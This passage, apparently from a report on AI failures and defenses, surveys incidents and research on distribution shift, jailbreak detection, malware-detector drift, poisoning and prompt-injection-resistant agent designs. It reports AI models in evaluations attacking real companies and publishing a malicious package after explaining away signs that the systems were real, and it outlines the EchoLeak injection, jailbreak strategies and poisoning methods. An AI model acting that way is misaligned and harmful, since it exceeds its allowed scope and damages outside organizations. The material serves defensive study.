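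Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how three models behaved. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional target, and continued after recognizing that the company was real. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public registry programmers use to install Python software, and 15 real systems ran it within about an hour. An internal research model broke into an unrelated company's application, then stopped when it realized the target was real.

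The testers had assumed that the environment was sealed, and the models largely assumed that whatever they could reach was part of the exercise. Early in its run, Mythos 5 reasoned that publishing the package would be wrong on the real internet. It then concluded that the internet was fake, partly because the systems' clocks showed the year as 2026, which was correct but unfamiliar to the model. Anthropic later suggested that its models may lean toward such conclusions because so many of their training environments are simulated. If so, this was a distribution shift that no attacker had caused, even though the models themselves were attacking other people's systems.

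Anthropic did not notice any of this as it happened. It began checking old tests on July 23, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs and found the three incidents by the next day. It could reach two of the three affected organizations, and neither had detected the intrusions. A fourth incident, from January, turned up in August among transcripts the original search had missed. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as severe.

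Anthropic also revised its explanation of the incidents. In July, it described them as closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' alignment. In September, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* concluded that the models had interpreted evidence selectively and acted recklessly. Researchers had restarted Mythos 5 from points in its transcript and edited the evidence to make it clearer that the systems were real. The model generally continued the attack and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Someone who classified the incidents from the July report alone would have attributed them to network settings and missed much of the problem.

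Anthropic wrote that its pre-release testing "did not anticipate" the incidents. It had never tried a cybersecurity exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no intended solution within its scope. But it had already reported milder forms of both behaviors in earlier models, and did not consider the incidents a new kind of misalignment. Checking every route to the internet before the tests began would also have helped reveal the misconfiguration.

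Anthropic has since added such exercises to its tests, introduced monitors that can halt a run, and set requirements for outside partners. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 case, two newer models took a severely harmful action about 30 percent of the time, versus about 80 percent for Mythos 5. Fixing the connection would not prevent every incident of this kind. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate case in which Mythos 5 took unauthorized actions during a British government test where it had internet access by design.

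### A chatbot that repeated its users

Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot meant to entertain young American adults, on Twitter in March 2016. Within hours it was posting racist messages, and Microsoft soon took it offline. A company spokesperson, quoted in eWeek's *Microsoft 'Deeply Sorry' for Tay's Twitter Rants*, blamed a coordinated effort by users to abuse Tay's "commenting skills". News reports at the time pointed to a feature that made Tay repeat whatever a user told it to.

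Microsoft's *Learning from Tay's introduction* (2016) describes the filters, studies with varied groups of users, and stress tests intended to make talking to its chatbot Tay a positive experience. Microsoft had also run a similar chatbot, XiaoIce, which about 40 million people used in China. The company recognized that Tay's users would be different, since it wanted to know whether such a chatbot would succeed in a "radically different cultural environment". But it still assumed that its tests and filters covered the ways Twitter users would misuse Tay. Its experience in China was weak evidence for this because XiaoIce's users were not the people who would attack Tay.

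In its post, Microsoft calls the gap a "critical oversight" for one specific attack, but maintains that nobody can predict every misuse without learning from mistakes. That may well be true of misuse in general, but this attack had a close precedent. In February 2015, Coca-Cola stopped a Twitter campaign that automatically turned negative messages into cheerful pictures, after the website Gawker got it to post lines from Hitler's *Mein Kampf*. A tester who knew of that episode could have tried making Tay repeat something offensive. Anybody on Twitter could see Tay's failure, so Microsoft did not need a monitoring system to learn of it. The company said it was working on the vulnerability and would bring Tay back only when it could better anticipate malicious users.

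### An email written for an assistant

The attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot, which answers office workers' questions using their emails and files, was harder to spot. In June 2025, the security company Aim disclosed a way to steal a worker's data through Copilot by sending the worker one email. Aim named the attack EchoLeak.

The email's instructions for Copilot were worded as if they were meant for the human recipient, which got them past the classifier that Microsoft used to detect prompt injections. When the worker later asked Copilot about a related subject, Copilot retrieved the email along with internal documents, followed the instructions, and put confidential information into the web address of an image. The worker's browser automatically tried to load the image, which sent the information to the attacker without the worker having to click on anything. Microsoft allowed images to load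 only from approved sites, so Aim routed the request through one of Microsoft's own services.

Copilot's design depended on the assistant treating retrieved text as information to report, even when a stranger had written it. The classifier depended on malicious instructions appearing to be addressed to an AI. Aim deliberately broke both assumptions as part of its research and reported the flaw to Microsoft privately. Microsoft fixed it on its own servers and said no customers had been affected. EchoLeak therefore shows that a deployed product was vulnerable, but not that criminals had used the method.

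Kai Greshake and colleagues had already described the general method of this kind of attack in *Not What You've Signed Up For* (2023), including instructions hidden in emails. In August 2024, the security researcher Johann Rehberger published another way to steal data from Copilot, which also started with a malicious email but required the worker to click a link. Microsoft had built defenses against such attacks, and Aim designed its email to get around them, as attackers did with the defenses in the controlled tests of prompt injection.

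### Which incidents become public

These five incidents are well documented for reasons mostly unrelated to how typical they are. The board investigated Uber's crash because someone died. Tay failed in public, and a bystander filmed one of Waymo's cars. Security companies like Aim gain customers and prestige by publishing attacks, whereas a thief who found the same flaw would have kept quiet. Anthropic found its incidents because a competitor's disclosure prompted it to look.

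Companies also influence how their own failures are described. A company facing lawsuits or a regulator has a reason to call a failure unforeseeable or isolated. Safety investigators have some reason to call it foreseeable, because their job is to recommend improvements and an unforeseeable failure leaves them little to recommend. A report that relies on documents written before the incident is less affected by both pressures.

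Larger collections also miss cases. For *When Your AI Becomes a Target* (2024), Kathrin Grosse and colleagues combined published reports with incidents they had gathered themselves, and found only 32 AI security incidents. Many resulted from failures to follow established security and privacy practices, which suggests that ordinary precautions would have prevented a good number of them. Like the AI Incident Database, the collection leaves out attacks that nobody noticed.

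### What engineers say about failures

Surveys can reach companies that have never published an incident. In *Adversarial Machine Learning – Industry Perspectives* (2020), Ram Shankar Siva Kumar and colleagues at Microsoft interviewed people who built machine learning systems and people who handled security at 28 organizations. Interviewees at 25 of the organizations said they lacked the right tools to secure these systems. The sample was not random, and even a random sample of this size would only have placed the share among all such organizations between about 73 and 96 percent. The interviews also took place before chatbots became common.

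When Kumar and colleagues asked which attack would harm each organization most, interviewees most often named poisoning, in which an attacker corrupts a model's training data. The researchers suspected that Tay's fame was partly responsible. If so, the interviewees' fears reflected incidents that had made the news, and an organization that plans from such incidents may neglect attacks that haven't been publicized.

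For *Machine Learning Security in Industry* (2023), Grosse and colleagues surveyed 139 people who work with machine learning in industry. They found no company characteristic that predicted whether a company had encountered security threats to its machine learning. Companies that had been exposed to threats, or thought themselves likely targets, used more defenses. Companies may be adding defenses after a first attack, but the survey took place at a single point in time, so it cannot show whether the exposure or the defenses came first. The results also depend on companies noticing attacks, and the organizations that Claude broke into had not noticed.

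A later survey by Grosse's group, *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (2024), asked 271 practitioners how their systems worked and compared the answers with the six attacks that researchers had studied most. All six were possible in some real systems, but researchers often assumed that attackers had access to information that is not usually available in practice. Developers who took their lists of attacks straight from research papers would therefore spend some effort defending against attackers with access that real ones usually lack.

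Most failures that engineers deal with don't involve an attacker. For *Operationalizing Machine Learning* (2022), Shreya Shankar and colleagues interviewed 18 machine learning engineers who worked on products including chatbots, self-driving cars and financial software. A few mistakes came up in several interviews, such as accidentally swapping the labels in the training data, but most were specific to one engineer's system. One engineer had forgotten to remove apostrophes and other special characters from text before giving it to a language model. In another system, the value used to fill in missing data had become corrupted.

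Bugs in the developers' own software can cause a distribution shift even when the outside world stays the same, by changing inputs before they reach the model. They are easy to miss because the model still produces an answer and nothing crashes. Differences between test software and the real product also caused most of OpenAI's largest forecasting errors.

The engineers relied more on recovering quickly than on predicting each bug. They retrained models often, kept older or simpler versions to fall back on, and added hand-written rules to catch bad outputs. This makes sense if most bugs are new, which the Good–Turing estimate would suggest when so many turn up only once. But 18 interviews can't establish a rate. Even if every engineer mentioned every problem they had, a problem affecting one engineer in ten would have a 15 percent chance of never coming up.

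Developers of AI agents also limited what they had to foresee. For *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025), Melissa Pan and colleagues surveyed 306 practitioners and interviewed 20 teams. About 68 percent of the agents in use took at most ten steps before a person had to intervene, and 74 percent of teams relied mainly on people to judge the results. Reliability was the teams' biggest difficulty. The figures describe practice in 2025, and agents can now work alone for much longer. They also come from teams whose agents had reached users, so they probably underrepresent projects abandoned because the agents failed too often.

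None of these surveys asked people which of their failures someone could have predicted. Kumar's interviews show that many organizations were poorly equipped to look for attacks, and Shankar's show that engineers kept running into bugs they had not listed. An engineer who had never thought of apostrophes could still have found the apostrophe bug by comparing the training text with the text the model received later.

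### Unforeseen or unforeseeable

In all five incidents, the general kind of hazard was foreseeable from earlier evidence. Uber had trained people to watch for pedestrians outside crosswalks, and Waymo had filed a recall over construction zones. Coca-Cola's campaign had shown that an automated account would repeat abuse, and researchers had described data theft by email, including from Copilot. Anthropic had already reported milder versions of its models' behavior.

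The result is different if a list has to be specific enough to write a test from. Uber and Waymo still had their hazards listed. Apparently nobody had listed the exact attack on Tay, the full chain of steps in EchoLeak or the combination of conditions in the Claude tests, although the knowledge needed to think of them was available. By this standard, three of the five cases were unforeseen, though all five could have been foreseen. EchoLeak is the clearest example, because Aim found it with the knowledge available at the time and before any known theft.

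Five incidents are too few to estimate a general rate. Even if they were a random sample and none were unforeseeable, as many as 45 percent of all failures could still be unforeseeable, at 95 percent confidence. A hazard that nobody can conceive of is also hard to recognize afterward, so such failures may be recorded under more familiar names or not at all.

Looking back also makes a useful list seem easier to write than it was, because the test includes only warnings that came true and leaves out the reasonable ones that did not. The Claude incidents required an open connection, a task with no solution inside the exercise, and a model that tended to explain away the evidence. A developer could have named each of these separately, but there are too many combinations to test them all, as with Koopman's pedestrians, poles and stop signs. Without an attacker, a developer can start with the most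 common or most dangerous combinations, but attackers look for the ones the developer left out, as Aim did when it addressed its instructions to a person.

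## Trials of detection, abstention and updating after release

Developers who can't test every combination of conditions before release can still try to repair failures quickly afterward, as the engineers in Shankar's interviews did. Someone has to notice that the model is failing, keep it from making decisions on inputs it handles badly, and get correct answers for some of those inputs. The developers then retrain the model and check that retraining hasn't made something else worse. Researchers have tested each of these steps, mostly on malware detectors and on filters that protect language models.

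### Noticing that a model is getting worse

The most direct way to detect a harmful shift is to count the model's errors. The method in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) raises an alarm when a model's average error in use exceeds its original error rate by more than a chosen tolerance. But counting errors requires correct answers, which often arrive late. *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (2025) points out that they may not exist yet, because some models predict events far in the future. Many monitors therefore check only the inputs and raise an alarm when these stop resembling the training data.

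Such an alarm can be needless. *When to Trust a PFN* (2026) counts a shift as harmful only if accuracy falls by more than chance would explain, which is about 4.8 percentage points in tests on 1,280 examples. In one test, a model that predicted incomes from 1994 census records was given examples only of men, yet it was 9.5 points more accurate on women. An input monitor could have correctly detected that change, but withdrawing the model would have been a mistake.

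An input monitor can also miss a harmful change, such as the concept drift that occurs when a reader unsubscribes from a newsletter. *WATCH* (2025) therefore runs two monitors, one that tracks only the inputs and one that also uses the correct answers. If both raise an alarm, the inputs have probably changed too much for the model to handle. If only the second does, concept drift is the likelier cause. This helps with diagnosis, but someone still has to supply the correct answers.

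Attacks are especially easy to miss because they may be rare. If 1,000 of a chatbot's million daily requests are jailbreaks, they make up 0.1 percent of the traffic and barely change its overall statistics.

In *Detecting Concept Drift in Evolving Malware Families Using Rule-Based Classifier Representations*, Kalný, Jureček and Stamp (2026) tested whether measures of drift warn of a loss of accuracy. They took the six largest families in a collection of Windows malware and trained a new decision tree, a set of if-then rules, on data from each two-month period. They measured how much the rules changed between periods and compared that with the change in accuracy in the next period.

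For trees that separated one family from harmless programs, the correlations averaged only about 0.2 in strength. A correlation of 0.2 accounts for about 4 percent of the variation. One measure had a correlation with later changes in accuracy of 0.8 for the wacatac family but −0.85 for cosmu, so an alarm tuned on one family would have been misleading for the other. There were few two-month periods to compare, so even correlations this strong may be partly due to chance.

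The average rose to 0.42 when the trees had to tell two malware families apart, but this was the best result among many combinations of measures and settings, so it probably overstates how well the method works. Telling families apart is also easier than telling whether a program is malicious, which is what most users need to know before installing it.

Another approach is to train a second model to predict the first one's errors, as Amoukou and colleagues did in work described by *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026). This can separate harmful shifts from harmless ones without new labels. But the second model is also trained on past data, so it may miss errors caused by an attack unlike any earlier one.

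### Deciding which inputs to leave to people

A malware detector can remain useful during a shift if it identifies the files it is likely to misjudge and leaves them to an analyst. Goldwasser and colleagues' guarantee for abstention required a whole batch of new inputs, but practical systems usually score each file separately. Transcend and its successor, Transcendent, score files this way using conformal prediction, which compares a new input with past examples whose answers are known. Yang, Lie and Papernot (2026) explain the calculation in *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection*.

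For each class, harmless and malicious, the method computes a p-value:

p = training examples in the class that are at least as unusual for it as the new file / all training examples in the class

A low p-value means the file would be unusual for that class. The file's credibility is its p-value for the class the detector chose, and its confidence is 1 minus its highest p-value for any other class. Transcendent can multiply the two and reject files with a low product. The table shows three invented files that a detector classified as harmless.

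| File | p-value, harmless | p-value, malicious | Credibility | Confidence | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical harmless file | 0.60 | 0.01 | 0.60 | 0.99 | 0.59 |
| Resembles both classes | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| Resembles neither class | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.99 | 0.02 |

As the last file shows, a detector's very high confidence that a file is unlike known malware is not enough reason to call the file harmless.

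If new harmless files come from the same distribution as the old ones, about 5 percent of them will have a p-value below 0.05 for the harmless class. A developer can therefore estimate how many harmless files a given threshold would send to analysts. The developer can't make a similar estimate for attacks, because attackers choose files that score well. In the version that Yang and colleagues tested, a file counts as typical of the harmless class if it lies far on the harmless side of the decision boundary. A malicious file that an attacker has altered to lie far enough on that side may therefore look more trustworthy than a real harmless one.

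Yang and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if the classifier called the malicious file harmless and the file was not among the most unusual ones, usually the top 500, that analysts would inspect. Some attacks that worked against the classifier did not work well against the drift detector. Abstention can therefore be an extra obstacle for attackers, but it requires a lot of work from analysts, who would have had to inspect 12 percent of the 4,103 files in the experiment's month of Android apps.

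Few companies could do that. In *DRMD*, McFadden and colleagues cite estimates that developers submit up to 10,000 apps a day to Google's store and that an average company can review about 80 files a day by hand. At those rates, a company could inspect 0.8 percent of the apps. An attacker could also fill a day's reviews with 80 bizarre but harmless files, pushing a better-disguised attack down the queue.

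Even so, some human review helps a good deal. When McFadden and colleagues let their detector pass 400 apps a month to analysts, roughly 9 percent of the total, its average F1 score rose from 61 to 75. Part of the gain comes from removing hard cases, but a detector can also learn when to abstain. They trained one by penalizing it for abstaining when it would have been right and rewarding it for abstaining when it would have been wrong. Their detectors beat the best conventional one by an average of about 14 points in the tests with abstention and 5 points in those without it, although both margins varied widely between tests.

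The share of files rejected does not reliably predict changes in the whole system's accuracy. In Kalný and colleagues' comparison of malware families, the share rejected by the better of two versions of Transcendent had an average correlation of only 0.23 with later changes in accuracy.

### Getting correct answers for new inputs

Analysts' verdicts on rejected files can also serve as training data. In active learning, developers choose the new inputs most likely to improve the model, often those it classifies with the lowest confidence, and have people label only those.

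Anyone running a deployed model also has to decide when to retrain it. *Concept Drift Detection and Adaptive Retraining of Malware Classification Models* (Berruz Chungata, Jureček and colleagues, 2026) compared models that were never retrained, retrained on every batch of 50 malware files, or retrained only after a drift alarm. Retraining after alarms was nearly as accurate as retraining on every batch and required far fewer new models. Smaller batches would have raised alarms sooner, but their results were noisier.

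This result is compatible with Kalný and colleagues' weak correlations, though it looks more favorable to drift alarms, because a model may benefit from occasional retraining even if the alarms come at the wrong moments. None of the 400 experiments included models retrained equally often on a fixed schedule, which would have shown how much the timing mattered. Berruz Chungata and colleagues also adjusted their models using the test files, so they describe the accuracies as an upper bound.

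A cheaper option is to let the detector label its own training data. *JailbreaksOverTime* (Piet, Chow and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless requests dated from February to December 2023. A detector trained only on the first month missed 0.2 percent of jailbreaks at first and 5.5 percent nine months later, a 27-fold increase, though it declined much more slowly than LightGBM did on Android malware. Piet and colleagues then retrained a detector every week, using its own verdicts as labels. With the false alarm rate held at 0.1 percent, this cut the share of missed jailbreaks from 4 to 0.3 percent, about as well as having people label every request.

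Self-labeling worked because the jailbreaks changed slowly. The detector recognized most new variants, and training on them helped it detect the next ones. But a jailbreak it misses enters the training data as a harmless request, so the detector may learn to keep missing it. Piet and colleagues assumed that attackers did not know about the detector or adapt to it.

Piet and colleagues built a separate monitor for unfamiliar attacks. It separates the wording that might be a jailbreak from the harmful request, attaches that wording to other requests known to be harmful, and checks whether the language model answers them. At a false alarm rate of 1 percent, the monitor missed 4.1 percent of jailbreaks, whereas the self-trained detector missed 0.2 percent, but the monitor caught some computer-generated attacks that the detector had missed. That rate means 10,000 false alarms per million harmless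 requests, so they suggest using the monitor to alert analysts instead of automatically retraining on its verdicts.

### Blocking a jailbreak after one example

Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024), in *Rapid Response*, measured how much a defender can learn from a single successful attack. Their test, RapidResponseBench, uses six jailbreak strategies:

- rewriting a request until the model answers it
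- hiding the request inside a task such as completing a table
- asking the model to add a warning instead of refusing
- showing it many examples of harmful answers
- leading up to the request over several turns
- writing the request in a cipher

The defender sees one or more successful examples of each strategy and updates a filter that screens requests. Peng and colleagues then attack again with different harmful requests, using the original strategies and variants that the defender hasn't seen. For example, the defender might see a request in a Caesar cipher, which shifts each letter along the alphabet, and later face one in Morse code. They also count how often the updated system refuses harmless requests from WildChat.

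One example is very little to train on, so all five defenses tested use a language model to write more. For each strategy, the model made 1,000 attempts to imitate the example while asking for other harmful things. The best defense retrained the filter on these imitations together with harmless requests. After one example of each strategy, it cut the attack success rate more than 240-fold on the same strategies and more than 15-fold on the variants. Across both kinds of attack, the success rate was 12 percent when the filter trained only on copies of the original examples and about 1.3 percent when it trained on the full set of imitations.

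Another defense used the examples to write text patterns for blocking requests. With one example, it cut attacks using the same strategies more than 15-fold but did much worse on the variants. A defender who tested only the original strategies could have overestimated how broadly the defense worked.

Peng and colleagues assumed that the defender notices successful jailbreaks by analyzing answers the model has already given. That is easier than blocking them in time, but a defender who misses an attack, as happened with Claude's intrusions, has no example to start a repair from. The benchmark's variants were also fixed in advance, but Peng and colleagues acknowledge that attackers who know how the defense updates itself may design attacks around it.

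### What a delay costs

Suppose, for illustration, that attackers send 1,000 jailbreaks a day and 40 percent succeed until the developer releases a patch, which cuts the success rate 15-fold. Before the patch, 400 attacks succeed each day. Afterward, about 27 do. Over 30 days, the totals are:

- no patch: 30 × 400 = 12,000
- patch after five days: 5 × 400 + 25 × 26.7 ≈ 2,670
- patch after one day: 1 × 400 + 29 × 26.7 ≈ 1,170

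With the one-day patch, about two-thirds of the successful attacks come after its release, so a more effective patch would help more than a faster one. If the same patch were released instantly, 800 attacks would still succeed, compared with about 450 for a patch that took a day but cut the success rate 240-fold.

Patching speed matters more if attackers adapt to each patch. Suppose they find a new variant every ten days that restores the 40 percent success rate, and each new patch again cuts that rate 15-fold. Over 30 days, about 1,920 attacks succeed if every patch takes one day, and 6,400 if every patch takes five. The delay starts at the first successful attack, so a variant that takes four days to detect and one day to patch has a five-day delay.

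The calculation treats every successful attack as equally harmful and none as catastrophic. Peng and colleagues say that rapid response suits cases where an attacker needs many successes to do serious damage. It would not suit a case where one answer could cause a disaster, because 400 attacks would succeed on the first day.

### A filter in daily use

*Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports how long repairs took on a commercial filter that screens requests to language models and the models' answers. The filter is sold by Sangfor, a Chinese security company where some of the researchers work. Sangfor's staff have used a largely automated system to update it since April 2026.

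The system looks for harmful topics that are missing from the training data by measuring how far each conversation is from its ten nearest training examples. It flags a conversation if that distance is greater than it is for 99 percent of the training examples. Even if ordinary traffic resembled the training data, this would flag about 10,000 of every million conversations, so the system groups similar ones and alerts staff only to groups of at least 30. Ming and colleagues considered automatic detection too unreliable for new jailbreaks, so staff find these through customers, their own attack exercises, research papers and security forums.

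Once staff have confirmed a threat and collected at least 30 examples, language models write about 4,000 harmful and harmless training examples. The system checks these, concentrates on those that are difficult for the current filter, and retrains the filter. A round takes 16 to 24 hours, including about two hours of staff time, compared with 40 to 90 hours for the earlier manual process. Between April and June, the system dealt with 14 of 15 new threats. It failed twice on an attack in a language with little training data, and staff took over.

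These results come from the company's own product, and the 16 to 24 hours do not include the time a threat went unnoticed. Still, they are evidence that a company can complete the whole repair in about a day under real conditions.

They also show that one repair may help little with the next threat. The original filter had an F1 score of 58 on requests disguised in mathematical symbols. Its score was only 69 after five updates for other threats, but reached 97 after an update for that disguise. Ming and colleagues were repairing failures faster, but most of the protection against each threat still came from an update made for it.

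### Attackers who respond to the update

The same attacker may try again after a filter is repaired. *Self-Evolving Defense* (Le, Gondi and colleagues, 2026) tested a defense for AI agents that changes while attackers are trying to beat it. After each task, a language model acting as judge reviews the record of the agent's actions. If the agent did something harmful, the defense writes a rule about what to look for and how to respond, and it adds relevant rules to the agent's instructions in later tasks. The agent's weights do not change.

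Le and colleagues used two existing attack programs that revise their prompts in response to the agent's answers, with a limited number of tries per harmful request. Against an undefended agent running DeepSeek-V4-Flash, X-Teaming succeeded on 50 percent of requests. The best fixed defense reduced this to 35 percent, and the changing defense reduced it to 8 percent. For AutoDAN-Turbo, the figures were 98, 80 and 18 percent. The changing defense had a much smaller advantage on Kimi K3, which already resisted these attacks better. Attacks on that model succeeded on 12 to 14 percent of requests with the best fixed defense and 10 to 11 percent with the changing one.

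In a separate run, X-Teaming's success rate was 23.4 percent with no defense, 13.4 percent when Le and colleagues stopped adding rules after the first 100 requests, and 9.4 percent when the defense kept adding them. The early rules thus accounted for 10 points of the 14-point drop, and continual updating for the other 4. Le and colleagues concede that the defense may work less well against attacks very unlike earlier ones. The attack programs adapted their prompts to the defense but were not designed to exploit the way it writes its rules.

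*NetGuise* (2026) studied a contest in which both sides retrained over several rounds. NetGuise is a program that disguises internet traffic to get it past a censor's classifier, so the censor is the defender. One round of retraining nearly neutralized two simpler disguises. Against NetGuise, the censor's gain from retraining was 19.6 percent in the first round, 10.4 in the second, 5.6 in the third and 3.3 in the fourth. After each round, NetGuise moved to rarer patterns that the censor had not yet learned. To cover those too, the censor would have had to block more aggressively and risk stopping legitimate traffic.

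### Keeping accuracy and resistance to attack

An update can improve a detector on ordinary inputs without making it harder to attack. In *REPLICANT*, McFadden and colleagues measured both performance on ordinary inputs and resistance to attack over three years of Android apps. The attackers in the table either had full access to the detector or saw only its verdicts.

| Detector | Average F1 score | Attack success, full access | Attack success, verdicts only |
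|---|---|---|---|
| Never updated | 26.7 | 99.9% | 93.9% |
| Retrained monthly on new apps | 49.8 | 98.2% | 88.5% |
| Adversarially trained before release | 29.5 | 0.1% | 0.4% |
| Adversarially trained, then retrained monthly | 47.9 | 19.4% | 20.6% |
| Retrained monthly on new apps and attacked versions of them | 49.0 | 0.6% | 0.8% |

Monthly retraining on 400 newly labeled apps nearly doubled the F1 score but left the attacks almost as successful as before. Adversarial training made the attacks less successful but did little to raise the F1 score. When McFadden and colleagues adversarially trained a detector once and then retrained it on ordinary new apps, it lost some of its resistance to attack. The combined method, which also added attacked versions of new malware every month, kept nearly all of the gains in both F1 score and resistance. An F1 score of 49 is still poor, however, so retraining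 recovered only part of the accuracy the detector had lost.

The attackers in this comparison had learned their methods before the updates began and did not change them afterward. The low success rates also depend on what attackers can do. In another test, McFadden and colleagues hardened detectors against half of the code fragments that attackers could insert into an app. Attackers limited to that half succeeded 8.7 percent of the time, while those who could use all the fragments succeeded 91.3 percent of the time. Whenever attackers found new fragments, the defender would have to identify them and repeat the hardening.

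### Harmless users and the release check

A filter that refused every request would stop every jailbreak, so developers also need to test an update on harmless requests. Peng and colleagues adjusted their best filter to keep its refusal rate about the same as before. They had also trained it on harmless requests from WildChat, the same source they used to measure refusals, so its refusal rate may be higher for other users.

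Even a small increase in wrongful refusals can affect many people. In the example with 1,000 jailbreaks a day, the patch prevents about 373 successful attacks daily. If the chatbot also receives a million harmless requests a day and the patch wrongly refuses an extra 0.1 percent of them, it refuses 1,000 more harmless requests each day. Whether the patch is worthwhile depends on how much harm the jailbreaks do.

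Rules learned from attacks can interfere with legitimate work. Le and colleagues gave an agent rules derived from harmful tasks, then tested it on harmless ones. Its refusal rate rose from zero to 5.1 percent on one set of tasks, and its score on them fell from 66.9 to 64.7. When the defense kept learning during the harmless tasks, the score fell further, to 63.1. The judge classified some legitimate steps as harmful, such as paying an investigator through a hidden website, and the resulting rules blocked similar tasks.

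An update can also reduce wrongful refusals. Sangfor's original filter caught 97.4 percent of harmful role-play requests but blocked 66.9 percent of harmless ones. In an experiment, Ming and colleagues retrained it on difficult harmful and harmless examples, after which it caught 97.7 percent of the harmful requests and blocked 1.7 percent of the harmless ones. Counting only missed attacks would have shown almost no improvement.

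Ming and colleagues' system releases an update only if the filter's F1 score is at least 95 on the new threat and has dropped by no more than five points on any earlier threat since the previous version. Small losses could still add up, lowering an old score by as much as 30 points over six updates. In practice, after six updates, the filter's score on the first threat was less than half a point below its level after the first update, and its scores on six general tests were about the same as before or slightly better. The system rebuilds the filter from the same base model each time, using training data for all past threats, which helps the filter retain what it learned earlier.

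### False data in the update

Regular updates give attackers more chances to poison the training data, which can turn a detector's need for recent data into a weakness.

An attacker can corrupt the labels used to train a malware detector. *Weaponizing Ground Truth* (2026) describes how changing a few bytes in a file can reverse the verdict of the antivirus programs that supply the labels, while a machine learning detector still finds the file nearly identical to the original. A developer who trains the detector on the file and its false label teaches it to treat similar malware as harmless. The attack can also make a detector block someone's legitimate software.

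Yang and colleagues describe a second method, which checking every label would not stop. The attacker adds an unusual but harmless pattern to harmless programs and uploads them to a service from which developers collect new files. The files are correctly labeled harmless, but if the detector trains on enough of them, it may learn to treat the pattern as a sign that a file is harmless. The attacker can later add the pattern to malware. Active learning may help the attacker, because it often selects unusual files for training.

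An attacker may need to plant many files. *Effectiveness of Adversarial Benign and Malware Examples in Evasion and Poisoning Attacks* (2025) cites an experiment in which a detector missed more than 80 percent of the attacker's chosen malware after the attacker supplied 15 percent of its training data. That share would be 1,500 files in a training set of 10,000, but only 60 if a developer retrained on just the latest 400 files.

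Ming and colleagues keep a person at the start of each update partly to make poisoning harder. That person can reject a suspicious group of examples or correct a false label, but a harmless file with a hidden pattern is harder to catch. Its label is already correct, and the pattern does no damage until the attacker uses it in malware.

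## Designs that limit harm from inputs nobody recognized

An analyst will find nothing wrong with a harmless file that contains a hidden pattern, and even a well-maintained filter misses some attacks. Developers can plan for those misses by limiting what the system can do, whatever input it receives. Banks similarly limit daily cash withdrawals, which caps the daily loss from a stolen card even if nobody has noticed the theft.

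Limits like this still require the developer to list harmful actions, but for an email assistant, that list is much easier to write than a list of harmful inputs. A stranger can word a message in endless ways, while the assistant may have only a dozen tools for jobs such as reading, sending and deleting mail. The developer also has to consider combinations of tools. In the EchoLeak attack on Copilot, reading internal documents and loading images were both routine, but together they let a stranger extract internal data.

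### Fewer permissions

The simplest limit is least privilege, which means giving a program only the permissions its task requires. In the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), cybersecurity agencies from five countries recommend it for AI agents. In one of their examples, an organization lets an agent install security patches and gives it write access to all files. An insider with no special authority asks it to apply a patch and "clean up the firewall logs." The agent deletes the logs because its permissions allow it. Without write access to the logs, it could not have deleted them, however the insider worded the request.

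Permissions can also depend on what the agent has just read. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, David C recommends a rule from an online discussion. Under this rule, when a language model processes text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. An assistant that has opened a stranger's email could then do only what the company would let the stranger do. But this would also stop the assistant from adding the stranger's proposed meeting to a private calendar, which is the kind of job people want an assistant for.

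### What happens to a planted instruction

Suppose a user tells an assistant, "Find Bob's address in my last email and send him a reminder about tomorrow's meeting." An attacker has planted a line in that email telling the assistant to forward the user's tax documents to an outside address.

In an ordinary assistant, one model receives the user's request and the email as a single stream of text. Nothing in the model's design marks the request as an instruction and the email as material to read. The model may ignore the line planted in the email, or it may find the tax documents and send them.

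The software developer Simon Willison proposed splitting the work between two models in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (2023). A privileged model can use tools but never reads the email. It plans the steps from the user's request alone: fetch the last email, get Bob's address from it, send the reminder. A quarantined model reads the email and returns the address, but has no tools. The planted line about tax documents has no effect because no step in the plan opens them.

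The attacker can still change the plan's data. If the planted line instead claims that Bob has a new address, the quarantined model may return the attacker's address, and the reminder would go there. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025) pointed out this weakness with an example in which Bob is supposed to receive a document.

Debenedetti and colleagues' system, CaMeL, keeps the two models and adds a program that checks each step. The privileged model writes its plan as code in a restricted form of Python. A special interpreter runs the code and tags every value with where it came from and who may read it, as *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains. In our example:

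1. The interpreter fetches the email and tags it as untrusted.
2. The quarantined model returns an address. The interpreter gives it the same tag, because it came from the email.
3. Before sending the reminder, the interpreter applies a rule that the recipient must be trusted. If the address is one the user already trusts, the reminder goes out. If not, the interpreter can ask the user.

The attacker's address therefore triggers a question even if the planted line's wording is new. Willison describes this rule in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (2025). The rule checks only whether the recipient is trusted, so an attacker could still get the reminder sent to the wrong trusted contact. The separation also doesn't ensure that an email's content is true, so if the user had asked for a summary, the quarantined model could have returned a false one.

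### What the separation costs

The revised version of Debenedetti and colleagues' paper reports that CaMeL completed 77 percent of the 97 ordinary tasks in AgentDojo, compared with 84 percent for an undefended agent. Later tests found a much larger gap. The table compares CaMeL with a different alternative in each test.

| Tasks | Alternative | Completed by the alternative | Completed by CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
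| 97 AgentDojo tasks, original test | Undefended agent | 84% | 77% |
| The same 97 tasks, June 2026 | A rival defense | 61% | 30% |
| 16 AgentDojo banking tasks | CaMeL with its policy checks off | 67–71% | 37.5% |
| 60 open-ended tasks | Undefended agents | 10–60% | 0% |
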